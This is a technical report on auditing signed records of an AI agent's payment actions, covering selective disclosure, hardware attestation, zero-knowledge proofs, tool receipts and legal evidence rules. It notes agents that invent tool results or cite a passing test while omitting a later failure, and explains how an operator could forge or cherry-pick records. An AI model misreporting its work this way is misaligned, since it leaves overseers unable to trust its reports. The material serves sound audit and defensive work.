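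Brömme and Figuera emphasize independence more. Brömme argues that an append-only log controlled by the operator may reveal tampering, but the company must still trust the operator. Figuera wants the service to sign each record and publish it in a log with independent witnesses.

Sahu's argument is a good reason not to require a connection for every check, but it gives weaker support for doing without outside evidence. An agent that pays suppliers through a bank is already online. Even without a connection, an auditor can check a SCITT proof, and a site can send out a checkpoint on paper, since a checkpoint needs little more than a count, a hash and a signature.

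Public logs reduce privacy. Even with Sello's encryption, anyone can see which service signed a record and which records belong to the same token. If only the company and the operator are involved, a signed checkpoint sent to the company every evening protects against later truncation without this disclosure. A public log is worthwhile when auditors, insurers or other customers rely on the same history and have no other way to compare their copies.

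## Proving one field while hiding the others

Auditors, insurers and other customers who check the same records do not all need to see the same fields. In the payment dispute, an outside auditor may need to confirm that the September record named Keller as the approver, but does not need to see the price, the supplier or the agent's prompt, which may contain customer data. But an ordinary signature covers all the fields together, so if the company blacks out any field, the check fails.

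If the operator signs commitments to the fields instead of the fields themselves, it can then reveal one field and keep the others secret. This is called selective disclosure.

### Hiding and binding

Let *c* = Commit(*v*, *r*) be the commitment to a value *v* with a random salt *r*. The owner opens it by revealing *v* and *r*. A good commitment has two properties:

- Binding: nobody can feasibly find two different values that open the same commitment, whatever salts they choose.
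- Hiding: someone who picks two values and receives a commitment to one of them cannot tell which one it is, except by guessing.

A plain SHA-256 digest is binding because collisions are infeasible to find, but it is not hiding. If the operator replaces a yes/no field with its digest, anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which result matches. A small sum of money is hardly safer, because there are only a million possible amounts below €10,000, counting in cents, and a laptop can hash them all in about a second. If the operator hashes the field together with a secret random salt of 16 bytes, a guesser would also have to find the right salt among 2¹²⁸ possibilities, even if the field has only two possible values.

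Kao proves that fixed-size records are binding and compares this property to the binding property of commitments. The fields in those records are unsalted hashes, so although the fixed size hides the length of the original data, anyone can still test a guess about a yes/no value. Mih gives up hiding in the `reason_digest` field, which is a digest of the rule that stopped an action, the limit and the observed value. Two programs that refuse an action for the same reason should produce the same digest, and a fresh salt would make the digests differ. Because the field has no salt, an outsider who knows the rule and the €1,000 limit can try amounts until the digest matches.

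*ClaimReceipt* (2026), a design for checking evaluations of AI agents, has to protect the highest price a buyer would pay, which is also easy to guess. It computes

*c* = HMAC(*n*, tag ‖ length of *x* ‖ *x*),

where *x* is the data and *n* is a fresh secret value of 32 bytes. Unlike a shared authentication key, *n* serves only one commitment, and the owner reveals it to open that commitment. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, uses the same method to hide the arguments of tool calls.

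### A record with five hidden fields

Farley's format has an optional commitment mode that combines the commitments into one hash. Suppose the operator hides five fields of the payment record: `amount_cents`, `approved_by`, `currency`, `payee` and `prompt`. For each field, the software generates a separate salt and writes a small JSON object in JCS form:

```
{"name":"approved_by","salt":"...","value":"m.keller"}
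```

Each commitment includes the field's name to stop anyone from passing off one field as another. Without the name, the operator could open the commitment to `requested_by` and present its value as `approved_by`, because a value like "m.keller" could appear in either field.

The software then sorts the objects by name and hashes each one with the prefix byte 00, which gives the leaf hashes *L*₀ to *L*₄. It combines them with the function N into a Merkle tree, as a transparency log does with whole records:

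```
A = N(L0, L1)      amount_cents, approved_by
B = N(L2, L3)      currency, payee
C = N(A, B)
root = N(C, L4)    L4 is prompt
```

The operator puts the root into the payload as `committed_fields_root` and signs the payload as usual. The tool name, the decision and the time can stay readable.

To prove the approver, the company sends the auditor the signed record, the name `approved_by`, the value "m.keller", its salt, the position 1, the tree size 5 and the sibling hashes *L*₀, *B* and *L*₄. The auditor:

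1. checks the signature with the operator's public key;
2. computes *L*₁ from the name, salt and value;
3. computes *A* = N(*L*₀, *L*₁), *C* = N(*A*, *B*) and N(*C*, *L*₄);
4. compares the result with the signed root, and rejects the disclosure if they differ.

This proof gives the auditor *L*₀, the hash for the amount. If the amount were hashed without a salt, the auditor could work it out from a proof meant to reveal only Keller's name.

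### One sibling, not three

The fields need different numbers of sibling hashes:

| Field to reveal | Position | Siblings |
|---|---|---|
| `amount_cents` | 0 | *L*₁, *B*, *L*₄ |
| `approved_by` | 1 | *L*₀, *B*, *L*₄ |
| `currency` | 2 | *L*₃, *A*, *L*₄ |
| `payee` | 3 | *L*₂, *A*, *L*₄ |
| `prompt` | 4 | *C* |

Farley splits a group of *n* leaves at the largest power of two below *n*. With five leaves, four go to the left and the fifth is alone on the right, so the fifth leaf's proof needs only *C*.

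Many programs instead pad a tree to the next power of two, which here is eight leaves. Such a program would reject the genuine proof because it would require three siblings for the fifth field: an empty sixth leaf, the hash of the empty seventh and eighth leaves, and *C*.

The mistake is easy to miss because a padded tree gives the same number of siblings, on the same sides, for the first four fields. A programmer who tests only the approver, or every field of a four-field record, will see no problem. Farley added an explanation of this case in August, after Msebenzi's review, and lists a record whose field count is not a power of two, such as five, among the minimum test data.

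### Salts of variable length

Some programs also produce a separate commitment for each field. For these, Farley requires SHA-256(salt ‖ value), with nothing between the two parts. The draft sets a minimum salt length of 16 bytes and recommends 32, but does not fix the length, so someone can move the boundary:

```
salt S          + "480000" = S480000
salt S plus "4" + "80000"  = S480000
```

Both lines give the same digest, so anyone who has the opening for €4,800 can present it as an opening for €800, which would need no approval under the contract. A verifier that relies on these separate commitments should accept only one salt length. The tree does not have this problem, because its leaves keep the salt and the value in separate JSON fields. *ClaimReceipt* avoids it by fixing the length of the secret value and including the length of the data.

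### SD-JWT, a list instead of a tree

SD-JWT, an internet standard by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell (2025), in *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, does the same job without a tree. It extends JSON Web Tokens, which websites often use for signed statements about a user. For each hidden field, the issuer writes a list of a salt, the name and the value, encodes it in base64url and hashes the encoded text. The signed payload contains the digests in shuffled or sorted order:

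```
{"tool":"send_payment","_sd":["X9yH...","TGf4...","JzYj..."]}
```

To reveal the approver, the company sends the encoded text for that field. The auditor hashes it and looks for the digest in the signed list. Since the hash covers the exact text that the company sends, nobody needs to canonicalize the field.

The auditor's software must reject any disclosed field whose digest is not in the list. Fett and colleagues warn that a naive program might copy the disclosed fields into the record without checking their digests. Anyone could then add an `approved_by` field after signing, and the signature on the payload would still be valid.

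| | Farley | SD-JWT |
|---|---|---|
| Signed data | one root | one digest per hidden field |
| Siblings needed | yes | no |
| Hash text to prove the approver among 5 fields | 256 characters | 215 characters |
| Hash text to prove one of 1,000 fields | up to 704 characters | 43,000 characters |

A tree is useful for records with many hidden fields, but it saves nothing when there are only five. Farley recommends SD-JWT to anyone who works with JSON Web Tokens and does not need a tree.

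### What the auditor learns

If the signature and the proof are valid, the auditor knows that the field's name and value were fixed when the operator signed the root. If the operator signed a root in September without committing to an approver, it cannot add one to that root in October, though it can still sign a new root.

The auditor does not learn the other values, their names, or how many there are. The signature covers the root but not the tree size, which comes with the proof. If the company reveals the prompt and says that it is at position 1 of 2, instead of position 4 of 5, the auditor computes the same N(*C*, *L*₄) and accepts. With SD-JWT the auditor can count the digests, but issuers may add decoys, digests of random numbers that correspond to no field.

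A hidden field can change the meaning of a revealed one. Suppose the record also contains `approved_up_to_cents` with the value 100000. If the operator reveals only `approved_by`, the auditor will think Keller approved the full payment, when he or she approved only up to €1,000. The auditor should decide in advance which fields are necessary and reject any disclosure that omits one. Fett and colleagues require this for fields that determine whether a token is valid, such as its expiry date, and forbid issuers from making those fields hideable.

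A dishonest operator could also commit to two fields called `approved_by`, one with "m.keller" and one with "none", then reveal the first to the auditor and the second to the company, each with a valid proof. SD-JWT verifiers reject a repeated name, but only if they receive both disclosures. The company can protect itself by getting every value and salt along with the record in September and recomputing the root. It can then pass on single fields to others.

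Hiding whole records can mislead in the same way. In Ghosh's protocol, an agent attaches log records to its messages as evidence. Ghosh states that the receiver cannot conclude from these records that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which ones to disclose. In an evaluation, the protocol accepted 10 of 712 false messages. In all 10, the sender cited a passing software test and left out a later failure.

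Someone who forwards an SD-JWT can also remove disclosures without invalidating it. To prevent this, the company can sign a hash of the token and the chosen disclosures, together with the auditor's name. The auditor then knows that nobody else changed the selection, but not whether it is fair. Farley leaves a comparable feature to a future revision.

Selective disclosure also doesn't stop two recipients from combining the fields they were shown. If the company shows the amount to one auditor and the approver to another, both receive the same signature and root, so by comparing these they can tell that the fields belong to one payment.

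### "Satisfied" without a source

The optional `evidence` field in Farley's format lists the grounds for a decision. Each entry has a subject such as "authorization", a state such as "satisfied" or "failed", and a source, which may include another party's signature. If the operator could hide only the source, the auditor would see "authorization: satisfied" and might assume that Keller or the bank had confirmed it, even though the operator might have written the entry alone.

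Farley therefore forbids showing the subject and state of an entry without its source. The operator must reveal the whole entry or none of it.

Under the rule, the operator can still show an entry marked "satisfied" and withhold another marked "failed". Farley permits this and tells verifiers not to assume they have seen every entry. The company could ask the operator to include the number of entries as a readable, signed field, so that an auditor notices when some are missing.

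### Deleting a salt

If the operator and everyone else who has the salt for `approved_by` delete it, nobody can open that commitment. Someone who suspects that the value was "m.keller" cannot confirm it, because the salt could be any of at least 2¹²⁸ values. The signature, the links between records and the proofs for the other fields still work, provided that the operator keeps *L*₁, which is needed to prove the amount. But neither the company nor Keller can now use the root to prove who the record named.

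Deletion works only if no copy survives. An auditor who received the disclosure in October has the salt too. Programs may also derive many salts from one master secret, and whoever has that secret can recompute them all. Farley allows this only if erasing one person's secret cannot affect anyone else's commitments, and recommends a fresh random salt for each field instead. *Agent Flight Recorder* has a similar weakness. It encrypts each event with a separate key, so an operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. But it derives those keys from one key for the whole period, so a court that obtains that key can read every event.

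Salts are relevant to the GDPR, the EU data protection law that gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many cases. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed limits on what agents may do, commits to sensitive arguments so that its log need not store personal data in bulk. Someone must still keep the data elsewhere for it to be revealed later.

The most detailed official guidance concerns blockchains, which also make it hard to delete a single entry. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat a salted hash of personal data as personal data. Once the salt is deleted, the hash should no longer be linkable to the original data, provided that the salt never leaked and the hash function remains secure. The Board also expects organisations to erase any other data that could reasonably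 identify the person. If the company's approval list shows that only Keller could approve payments on 14 September, deleting the salt does little to hide who approved a payment that day.

The EDPB is more confident about commitments that are perfectly hiding, meaning that even unlimited computing power could not reveal the value. It considers such a commitment useless to anyone once the original data and the opening are gone. Farley's salted hashes do not meet this standard, because unlimited computing power could search all the salts. *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a note from the law firm Slaughter and May, criticises the guidelines for not explaining further when hashing makes data anonymous. If Keller requests erasure, an operator therefore cannot be sure that deleting the salt is enough, and deleting it destroys evidence the company may need.

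## Judging whether the recorded action really happened

Suppose the company received the operator's record on 14 September, the day of the payment, and every check passes. The record names Keller as the approver and gives the outcome as "executed". The operator's software could have written both fields even if Keller had approved nothing and no money had moved. The company can detect later changes to signed fields but, as Msebenzi concedes, not a signer who lies when signing. It therefore has to ask what the signer could have known and who else can confirm it.

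### Permission and execution

Farley's decision record gives only the result of a policy check, so "allow" doesn't show that the action took place. Farley warns that reviewers mistakenly conclude that an action took place because the policy permitted it, or that something blocked the action because they find no record of its execution.

Farley proposes issuing a second record after the tool returns, to link the decision to the observed result. None of the draft's six record types is meant for this, so an operator has to define its own. Farley suggests recognising the second record by two optional fields, the duration of the tool call and `sandbox_state`, which indicates whether the agent ran in an isolated environment. `sandbox_state` is a poor marker because the draft elsewhere defines it as the state at the time of the decision and uses it in a sample record of an agent starting up. The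 company should ask for a separate record type for completed actions.

The reverse mistake is to treat an executed action as an authorised one. Msebenzi's records can contain a `gate` object, which is meant to link an action to the check that permitted it. A verifier would follow a reference to the earlier authorisation and confirm that the authorisation covered the same request. But in Msebenzi's own software, the reference points to the record itself, so it is not evidence of earlier permission.

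### Model names and good results

An operator that charges for an expensive model could run a cheap one and sign records that name the expensive one. Msebenzi's format has an `agent` field for the vendor and version of the software, but the operator's software fills it in, and Msebenzi doesn't treat it as cryptographic evidence. Farley's format includes a signed manifest for each agent, with an identifier, a version number and a public key. None of these depends on the model, so every signature stays valid if the operator swaps the model but keeps the manifest.

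Msebenzi points out that an operator can also honestly record an incorrect, useless or harmful result. For example, if the agent pays €4,800 on an invoice for €480, an accurate record of the payment will pass every check.

An agent can have many valid records and still be unsafe. Farley defines four trust tiers, which policy software uses to decide which tools an agent may call. Agents can reach the third tier by accumulating records of good behaviour, such as respecting a limit. An operator that signs these records itself can produce as many as it likes, which could give its agent access to more powerful tools.

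### A genuine camera and a false photograph

A case from photography shows how a valid signature can mislead without any forgery. In August 2025 Nikon released software that lets its Z6III camera sign photographs according to a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Nikon (2025) announced that users could "prove that a photo was taken with a Nikon camera".

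About a week later the photographer Adam Horshack got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes the steps:

1. Horshack used a second Z6III, without the signing function, to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!"
2. He moved the memory card to the camera that could sign.
3. He chose the photograph as the first frame of a multiple exposure, a mode that combines several pictures into one.
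4. He took the second frame with the lens cap on, so it was completely black.

The camera combined the frames and signed the result, and an online verification tool accepted it. Horshack later converted an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane into Nikon's file format, and the camera signed that too.

The signature correctly showed that the camera had signed the file, but it was a mistake to conclude that the camera had captured the scene. Horshack did not break the cryptography or steal the key, and nobody altered the picture after signing. An agent's runtime can produce a similarly misleading record if it signs whatever data another program gives it. C2PA (2025) states that its credentials are not a judgment of whether the information in them is "true".

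Nikon suspended the service and told users in September that it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued. According to the email quoted in PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the credentials on existing pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. Honest photographers lost their evidence too, because no one could tell their pictures from Horshack's by the signature alone.

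Revoking a certificate also has no effect on a verifier that does not check for revocation. PetaPixel reported that the available tools did not check by default, although Horshack's pictures failed when someone turned the check on. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) show that an Adobe tool still reported the signature on an AI-generated picture as valid, while another tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation. Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, which is hard to reconcile with PetaPixel's report that checks failed in September.

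The service was still disabled on 25 August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026). In October, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) listed no fix among the changes.

### A second signature from an independent party

If Keller or the bank signs a statement too, the company no longer depends on the operator's word alone. But the operator can make its own statement look like someone else's. Farley therefore sets four conditions before a verifier may treat an entry in the `evidence` field as independent support:

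1. The entry contains a signature from its source.
2. The verifier gets the source's public key from outside the record, and the key's identifier matches the one in the entry.
3. The verifier has grounds, also from outside the record, to believe that the record's signer does not control that key.
4. The signature is valid under that key for the claim in the entry.

Farley describes two forgeries that these conditions defeat. In the first, the operator copies the identifier of Keller's key into an entry marked "authorization: satisfied" without a valid signature from Keller. The operator then signs the whole record, so a program that checks only the outer signature will report success. In the second, self-corroboration, the operator signs the claim with its own key. The company already has that key, so this signature will also be valid.

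| Entry in the operator's record | Has a signature | Key from outside, identifier matches | Outside the operator's control | Signature valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keller's key identifier, no signature | no | yes | yes | no |
| Keller's key identifier, invented signature | yes | yes | yes | no |
| claim signed with the operator's record key | yes | yes | no | yes |
| claim signed with another key the operator controls | yes | yes | no | yes |
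| claim signed with a key only Keller controls | yes | yes | yes | yes |

As the fourth row shows, checking that the two keys differ is not enough, because one operator can have many keys and software cannot determine from a key who controls it. The company has to find out how Keller signs. If Keller clicks a button on the operator's website and the operator's server then signs with a key assigned to Keller, the third condition fails.

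Even when all four conditions hold, the company must trust that Keller protected the key and understood the request. It must also check that the claim refers to this payment. Farley recommends limiting the age of claims and requires that software displaying evidence clearly mark which entries have a verified independent signature.

### Comparing records from both ends of a call

The operator's software sends the payment order and the bank receives it, so each can sign its own record of the same call. If the bank uses a format like Sello, the company can compare the outcomes:

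| Operator's record | Bank's record | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| executed | success | the bank accepted the order, or both records are false |
| executed | denied | one record is false, or the operator's software misread the refusal |
| timed_out | success | the bank made the payment, but its answer arrived too late |
| blocked | success | the block failed, or the operator's record is false |

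The third row shows a mismatch that involves no dishonesty. The operator's software stopped waiting and recorded the information it had, so the company should not treat every mismatch as fraud.

The company has to pair the records before it can compare them. Farley reports a test in which eight records from two policy engines matched on a single `action_ref`, the hash that identifies an action. But two matching "allow" records don't show that a payment was made. A matching hash also doesn't show that different parties made the records, because an operator can put the same hash into a second record of its own.

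The two parties may also be relying on the same information. Msebenzi's record of a tool call can include a hash of the result, which here is the bank's response. If the bank's record contains the same hash, the company knows that both parties had the same response. But the hashes would also match if that response was wrong.

A better check is to ask someone who can observe the payment another way, such as the supplier, whether the €4,800 arrived. The company then has to trust that the supplier is not colluding with the operator, but it no longer depends on the bank's response to the agent.

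Msebenzi outlines an optional field that would tie a record to a payment system's proof of payment. A verifier could then check whether the operator had committed to any output for that payment. The field would not show that the goods or services arrived, and Msebenzi has not yet confirmed how it would work for any particular payment system.

### Hardware attestation of the signing software

Another approach is to establish which software signed the record. Farley intends `sandbox_state` to let auditors verify that an agent ran in isolation, but the signer fills in this field and can write "enabled" regardless. With hardware attestation, a chip vouches for the software instead. In outline:

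1. When the machine starts, it hashes each software component before running it and adds the result to a running digest, *m*ᵢ = H(*m*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(component *i*)).
2. The signing software creates its key pair in memory that other programs cannot read.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number *n*, so that the operator cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The chip returns Sign(chip key, *m* ‖ *n* ‖ H(*A*)), where *m* is the final digest and *A* is the public key for records.
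5. The verifier checks the chip's signature against a certificate from the manufacturer, and compares *m* with the digest of software it has reviewed.

If the check succeeds, the company knows that the reviewed software held the record key when the chip answered. If the key also cannot leave the protected memory and the software has no function for signing arbitrary text, the operator's employees cannot type a record by hand and sign it. An ordinary signature does not offer this protection against a dishonest operator.

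In return, the company has to trust the chip's manufacturer. It also has to trust that the chip can resist tampering by an operator who may have the machine in its own building, and that whoever reviewed the software found its flaws. The Z6III ran Nikon's genuine firmware, so attestation would not have exposed Horshack's method. Likewise, if the operator's approval page falsely reports that Keller clicked "approve", the attested software will record an approval.

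Physical sensors have the same limitation. Farley describes a sensor for refrigerated transport that contains a secure chip and signs its temperature readings in the same format as agent records. If someone put the sensor in a refrigerator and left the goods in the sun, the signed readings would be accurate for the refrigerator but not for the goods.

C2PA offers a rough substitute for checking the software directly. Each signing certificate contains a security level, which a certification authority assigns after examining evidence about the product's design and its state at the time. The level can be out of date if an attacker later compromises the product. C2PA says its certification programme allows testing by third parties. Golaszewski and colleagues object that certification relies largely on the makers' own reports, and that nobody examines how a product works or its source code. A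 company that relies on a security level should ask who tested the product.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's output

Hardware attestation can identify the model if the model runs on the attested machine. A zero-knowledge proof can also identify it, without special hardware on the verifier's side. The proof convinces a verifier that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data used in it, in this case the model's weights *w* (the numbers it learned in training).

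The model's developer first publishes a commitment *C* to the weights. For an input *x* and an output *y*, whoever runs the model then produces a proof that they know values *w* and *r* for which

*C* = Commit(*w*, *r*) and *y* = F(*w*, *x*),

where F is the model's calculation and *r* is the salt. The verifier can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. If the operator has used a cheaper model with different weights, it cannot feasibly produce a valid proof for the expensive one.

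The main practical obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, summarises several systems:

| System | What it can establish | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | a given model produced the output | thousands of times slower than running the model |
| zkAgent (2026) | a given model produced the output | minutes per query, on specialised hardware |
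| TensorCommitments (2026) | the model ran as claimed | the verifier needs a graphics processor |
| TOPLOC (2025) | whether someone substituted another model | no check on whether the output is correct |
| SPEX (2025) | statistical evidence from samples | suits batches, not single queries |

Basu argues for a competing method and is considering personal assistants that must answer in under a second, but a company investigating a disputed €4,800 payment can wait several minutes for a proof. The time a proof takes is a stronger argument against proving every step an agent takes than against proving one important decision, which can be done afterwards if the operator kept the exact input and settings.

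Basu's more fundamental objection is that a model can give a false answer even when it is calculated correctly. The operator also chooses the input, so it could write "Keller has approved this payment" in the prompt and then prove, truthfully, that the model answered "pay". Many models choose their words partly at random, so an operator could run the model repeatedly until it gave the desired answer and prove only that run. To prevent this, the parties would have to fix the random choices in advance. A proof about the model's output also doesn't show whether the software sent the corresponding order to the bank.

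The proof must also belong to the right record. If a committed field in Farley's format refers to a zero-knowledge proof, the proof has to incorporate the record's `committed_fields_root`. Otherwise, the operator could attach a genuine proof for one payment to the record of another.

### Basu's tool receipts

Basu's alternative, called NabaOS, checks an agent's answer against records of its tool calls. Suppose a user asks how many emails Alice has sent:

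1. The language model requests an email search.
2. The runtime performs the search and writes a record with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. It adds an HMAC made with a key that the model cannot access.
3. The model writes its answer, labels the source of each claim and cites the record. The labels, which Basu adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy, distinguish direct tool output from inference, for example.
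4. The checking software looks up the record, verifies the HMAC and compares the claim with the recorded result. If the model reports five emails and the record contains three, the software flags the claim.

Basu tested this on 1,800 simulated answers in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The test set had 600 correct answers and 1,200 with a deliberately inserted error, 200 for each of six types. The table compares NabaOS with the best of the other methods tested, a classifier that looks for suspicious features in the answer:

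| Inserted error | NabaOS detected | Classifier detected |
|---|---|---|
| a tool call that never happened | 94.2% | 65% |
| a wrong number of results | 87.6% | 71% |
| a wrong fact from the tool's output | 89.1% | 68% |
| an inference presented as a fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| "nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% | 60% |
| a source the agent never opened | 78.4% | 58% |

Overall, Basu reports that NabaOS detected 91% of the errors, wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added 12 milliseconds per answer. The classifier detected 68%, wrongly flagged 10% and added 50 milliseconds.

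The overall rate of 91% does not match the rates for the six types, which are equally common and average 87%. None of the six NabaOS rates corresponds to a whole number of answers out of 200, so Basu must have averaged several runs or counted something other than whole answers. The inserted errors are also mostly of kinds that the records can expose, and Basu acknowledges that real errors may be different and more subtle. The test supports the idea that tool records help to catch invented results, but the exact rates may not apply to agents in everyday use.

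The formula given for the HMAC covers only the record's identifier, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time, although Basu writes that changing the number of results invalidates the HMAC. Someone with access to the stored records could change the recorded number of results from three to five without invalidating it. The checking software would detect the change only if it still had the tool's original output and recounted the results.

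NabaOS suits people who run their own agent and worry that the model will invent a result. The most serious objection to using it in the payment dispute is that the operator runs the runtime, which holds the HMAC key, and so can create a valid code for any record. Replacing the HMAC with a digital signature would let the company check the records without the secret key, but the operator could still write false ones.

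Basu suggests that the two methods could work together. A zero-knowledge proof would show which model ran, and tool records would show whether the model's claims match the tools' results. NabaOS does not protect against a tool that returns false data, so the combination would still depend on the bank reporting accurately.

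## Using signed records with regulators and courts

So far the company has judged the operator's records for itself. If the dispute over the €4,800 goes further, the company will have to persuade a regulator or a judge, who will apply legal rules about keeping and proving records. Most of those rules are older than signed agent records, and a valid signature alone satisfies few of them.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

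The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness:

- Article 12 requires that these systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use.
- Article 19 requires the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep the logs under its control. The period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
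- Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified a match. For other high-risk systems, there is no comparable duty to log who approved a result.

None of the three articles requires a signature, a hash chain or any other protection against later changes. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use or outputs, but an operator that edits its own log is not a third party. A text file that the operator can edit could therefore satisfy Article 12. The Act relies on penalties instead. An authority can demand the logs, and a company that gives it false or misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1%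 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

Futurium's *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, written by the maker of a tool for signed records, argues that the Act requires records a stranger can recompute. The Act's wording does not support this, but the article is right that people usually request such records once trust has broken down. It gives the example of a dispute 18 months after the event. By then, a provider that kept its logs for only six months may have lawfully deleted them. Yamakawa sets minimum retention periods of six months, two years and five years for the draft's three levels, and provides for a "legal hold" that stops deletion during a lawsuit or investigation. The company should write a similar retention period and hold into its contract.

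None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the supporting technical standards were late:

| Type of system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use before these dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Michael Cooper, founder of the record-keeping company AGLedger, argues that the amendment changed when the logging duties apply, not what they require, according to Data Governance Signal's *AGLedger founder argues AI Act Omnibus delayed Article 12 logging duty*.

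Neither annex covers an agent that only pays supplier invoices, so the September payment would probably fall outside these duties even in 2028. The company's right to see the records depends on its contract.

### ISO/IEC 24970

A technical standard could make Article 12 more precise. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, but its published scope does not mention signatures.

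Voting on the draft of ISO/IEC 24970 ran from November 2025 to February 2026, according to the cover of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the text had reached the final draft stage by June. A European companion, prEN 18229-1, which is meant to connect the international text to the AI Act, was at an earlier stage. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* lists the European edition of ISO/IEC 24970 as unpublished, with a date of 14 June 2027.

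Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a provider meets a requirement if it follows a European standard that covers the requirement and is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Until the EU cites such a standard, an operator may follow ISO/IEC 24970 as good practice, but gains no legal presumption from it.

### Authenticity, admissibility and weight

A court may have to decide three separate questions about the September record:

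| Question | In the payment dispute | What a valid signature contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity: is the record what the party claims it is? | Did the operator's software create it on 14 September? | connects it to a key, but does not date it |
| Admissibility: may the court consider it? | Do the rules of evidence allow it? | helps to show authenticity, but does not answer other objections |
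| Weight: how much does it prove? | Does it show that Keller approved the payment? | rules out changes after signing, but not a false entry |

The company could accept that the record is authentic and admissible but still deny that Keller approved anything. In many European civil courts, judges are largely free to decide how much each piece of evidence proves, so the parties would mostly argue about how much the record proves. US federal courts have detailed rules about what evidence a jury may see.

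### Certificates instead of witnesses in US courts

Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 901(a), a party needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that a record is genuine. Traditionally, a witness provided it. Since December 2017, two rules have allowed a qualified person to certify electronic records in writing instead:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers a record that an electronic process or system generated, if the certificate shows that the system produces accurate results. The operator's engineer could certify how the software records payments.
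- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if a "process of digital identification" authenticates the copy. Usually an examiner hashes the original and the copy and certifies that the digests match.

The party offering the record must give its opponent reasonable written notice and make the record and the certificate available for inspection, so that the opponent can challenge them.

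A signature can support the certificate but does not replace it. Suppose an employee adds an `approved_by` field to the operator's log in October and an examiner copies the file in November. The examiner's digests of the original and the copy will match because the original already contained the added field, but a signature check can reveal the change.

Even a properly certified record may be wrong. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 902(13) deals with authenticity and does not establish reliability.

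The operator may also face a hearsay objection. The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside court if a party offers them to prove that they are true. US courts usually do not treat an automatically recorded time or amount as hearsay, because no person stated it. But if an employee typed "m.keller", the field contains that employee's statement.

The operator could rely on the hearsay exception for business records, which requires that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. An entry typed in October would fail this test. A timestamp token from September would help the operator show that it made the entry in time.

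The company has an easier task if it holds an earlier signed record that lists no approver. It could offer that record against the operator, because a party's own statement is not hearsay when its opponent uses it.

### Proposed Rule 707

US rule-makers have also considered a rule, proposed Rule 707, for AI output that resembles expert opinion. A party that offered such output without an expert witness would have to meet the reliability requirements for expert testimony. Furman describes a May 2026 redraft that would ordinarily require the party to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

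The rule would probably not apply to an entry showing only that an agent sent €4,800 at a certain time. But if the record also contained the agent's estimate that an invoice was 97% likely to be genuine, and the operator offered that estimate to prove the invoice was genuine, the operator would have to show that the estimate was reliable. A signature would not show this. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should consider which records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether others can reproduce or audit its output. Signed records could help with the audit.

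Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force. In May, the advisory committee decided not to publish the redraft for comment. In June, the committee above it also took no action and sent the proposal back for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule could not take effect for more than three years, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

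The committee is also holding a draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), in reserve. A party that alleged that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present supporting evidence. Its opponent would then have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than the usual one. The draft would not help the company if an employee had typed Keller's name into a log, because that involves no generative AI.

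### Presumptions under eIDAS

EU law links certain legal effects directly to the technology. Under the eIDAS regulation of 2014, which the EU extended in 2024, a court may not reject an electronic signature merely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. But only qualified services give the user the following advantages:

| Qualified service | Legal effect | Possible use in the payment case |
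|---|---|---|
| Signature, for a person | same effect as a handwritten signature | Keller signs the approval |
| Seal, for an organisation | presumption that the data is intact and its stated origin is correct | the bank seals its record of the payment |
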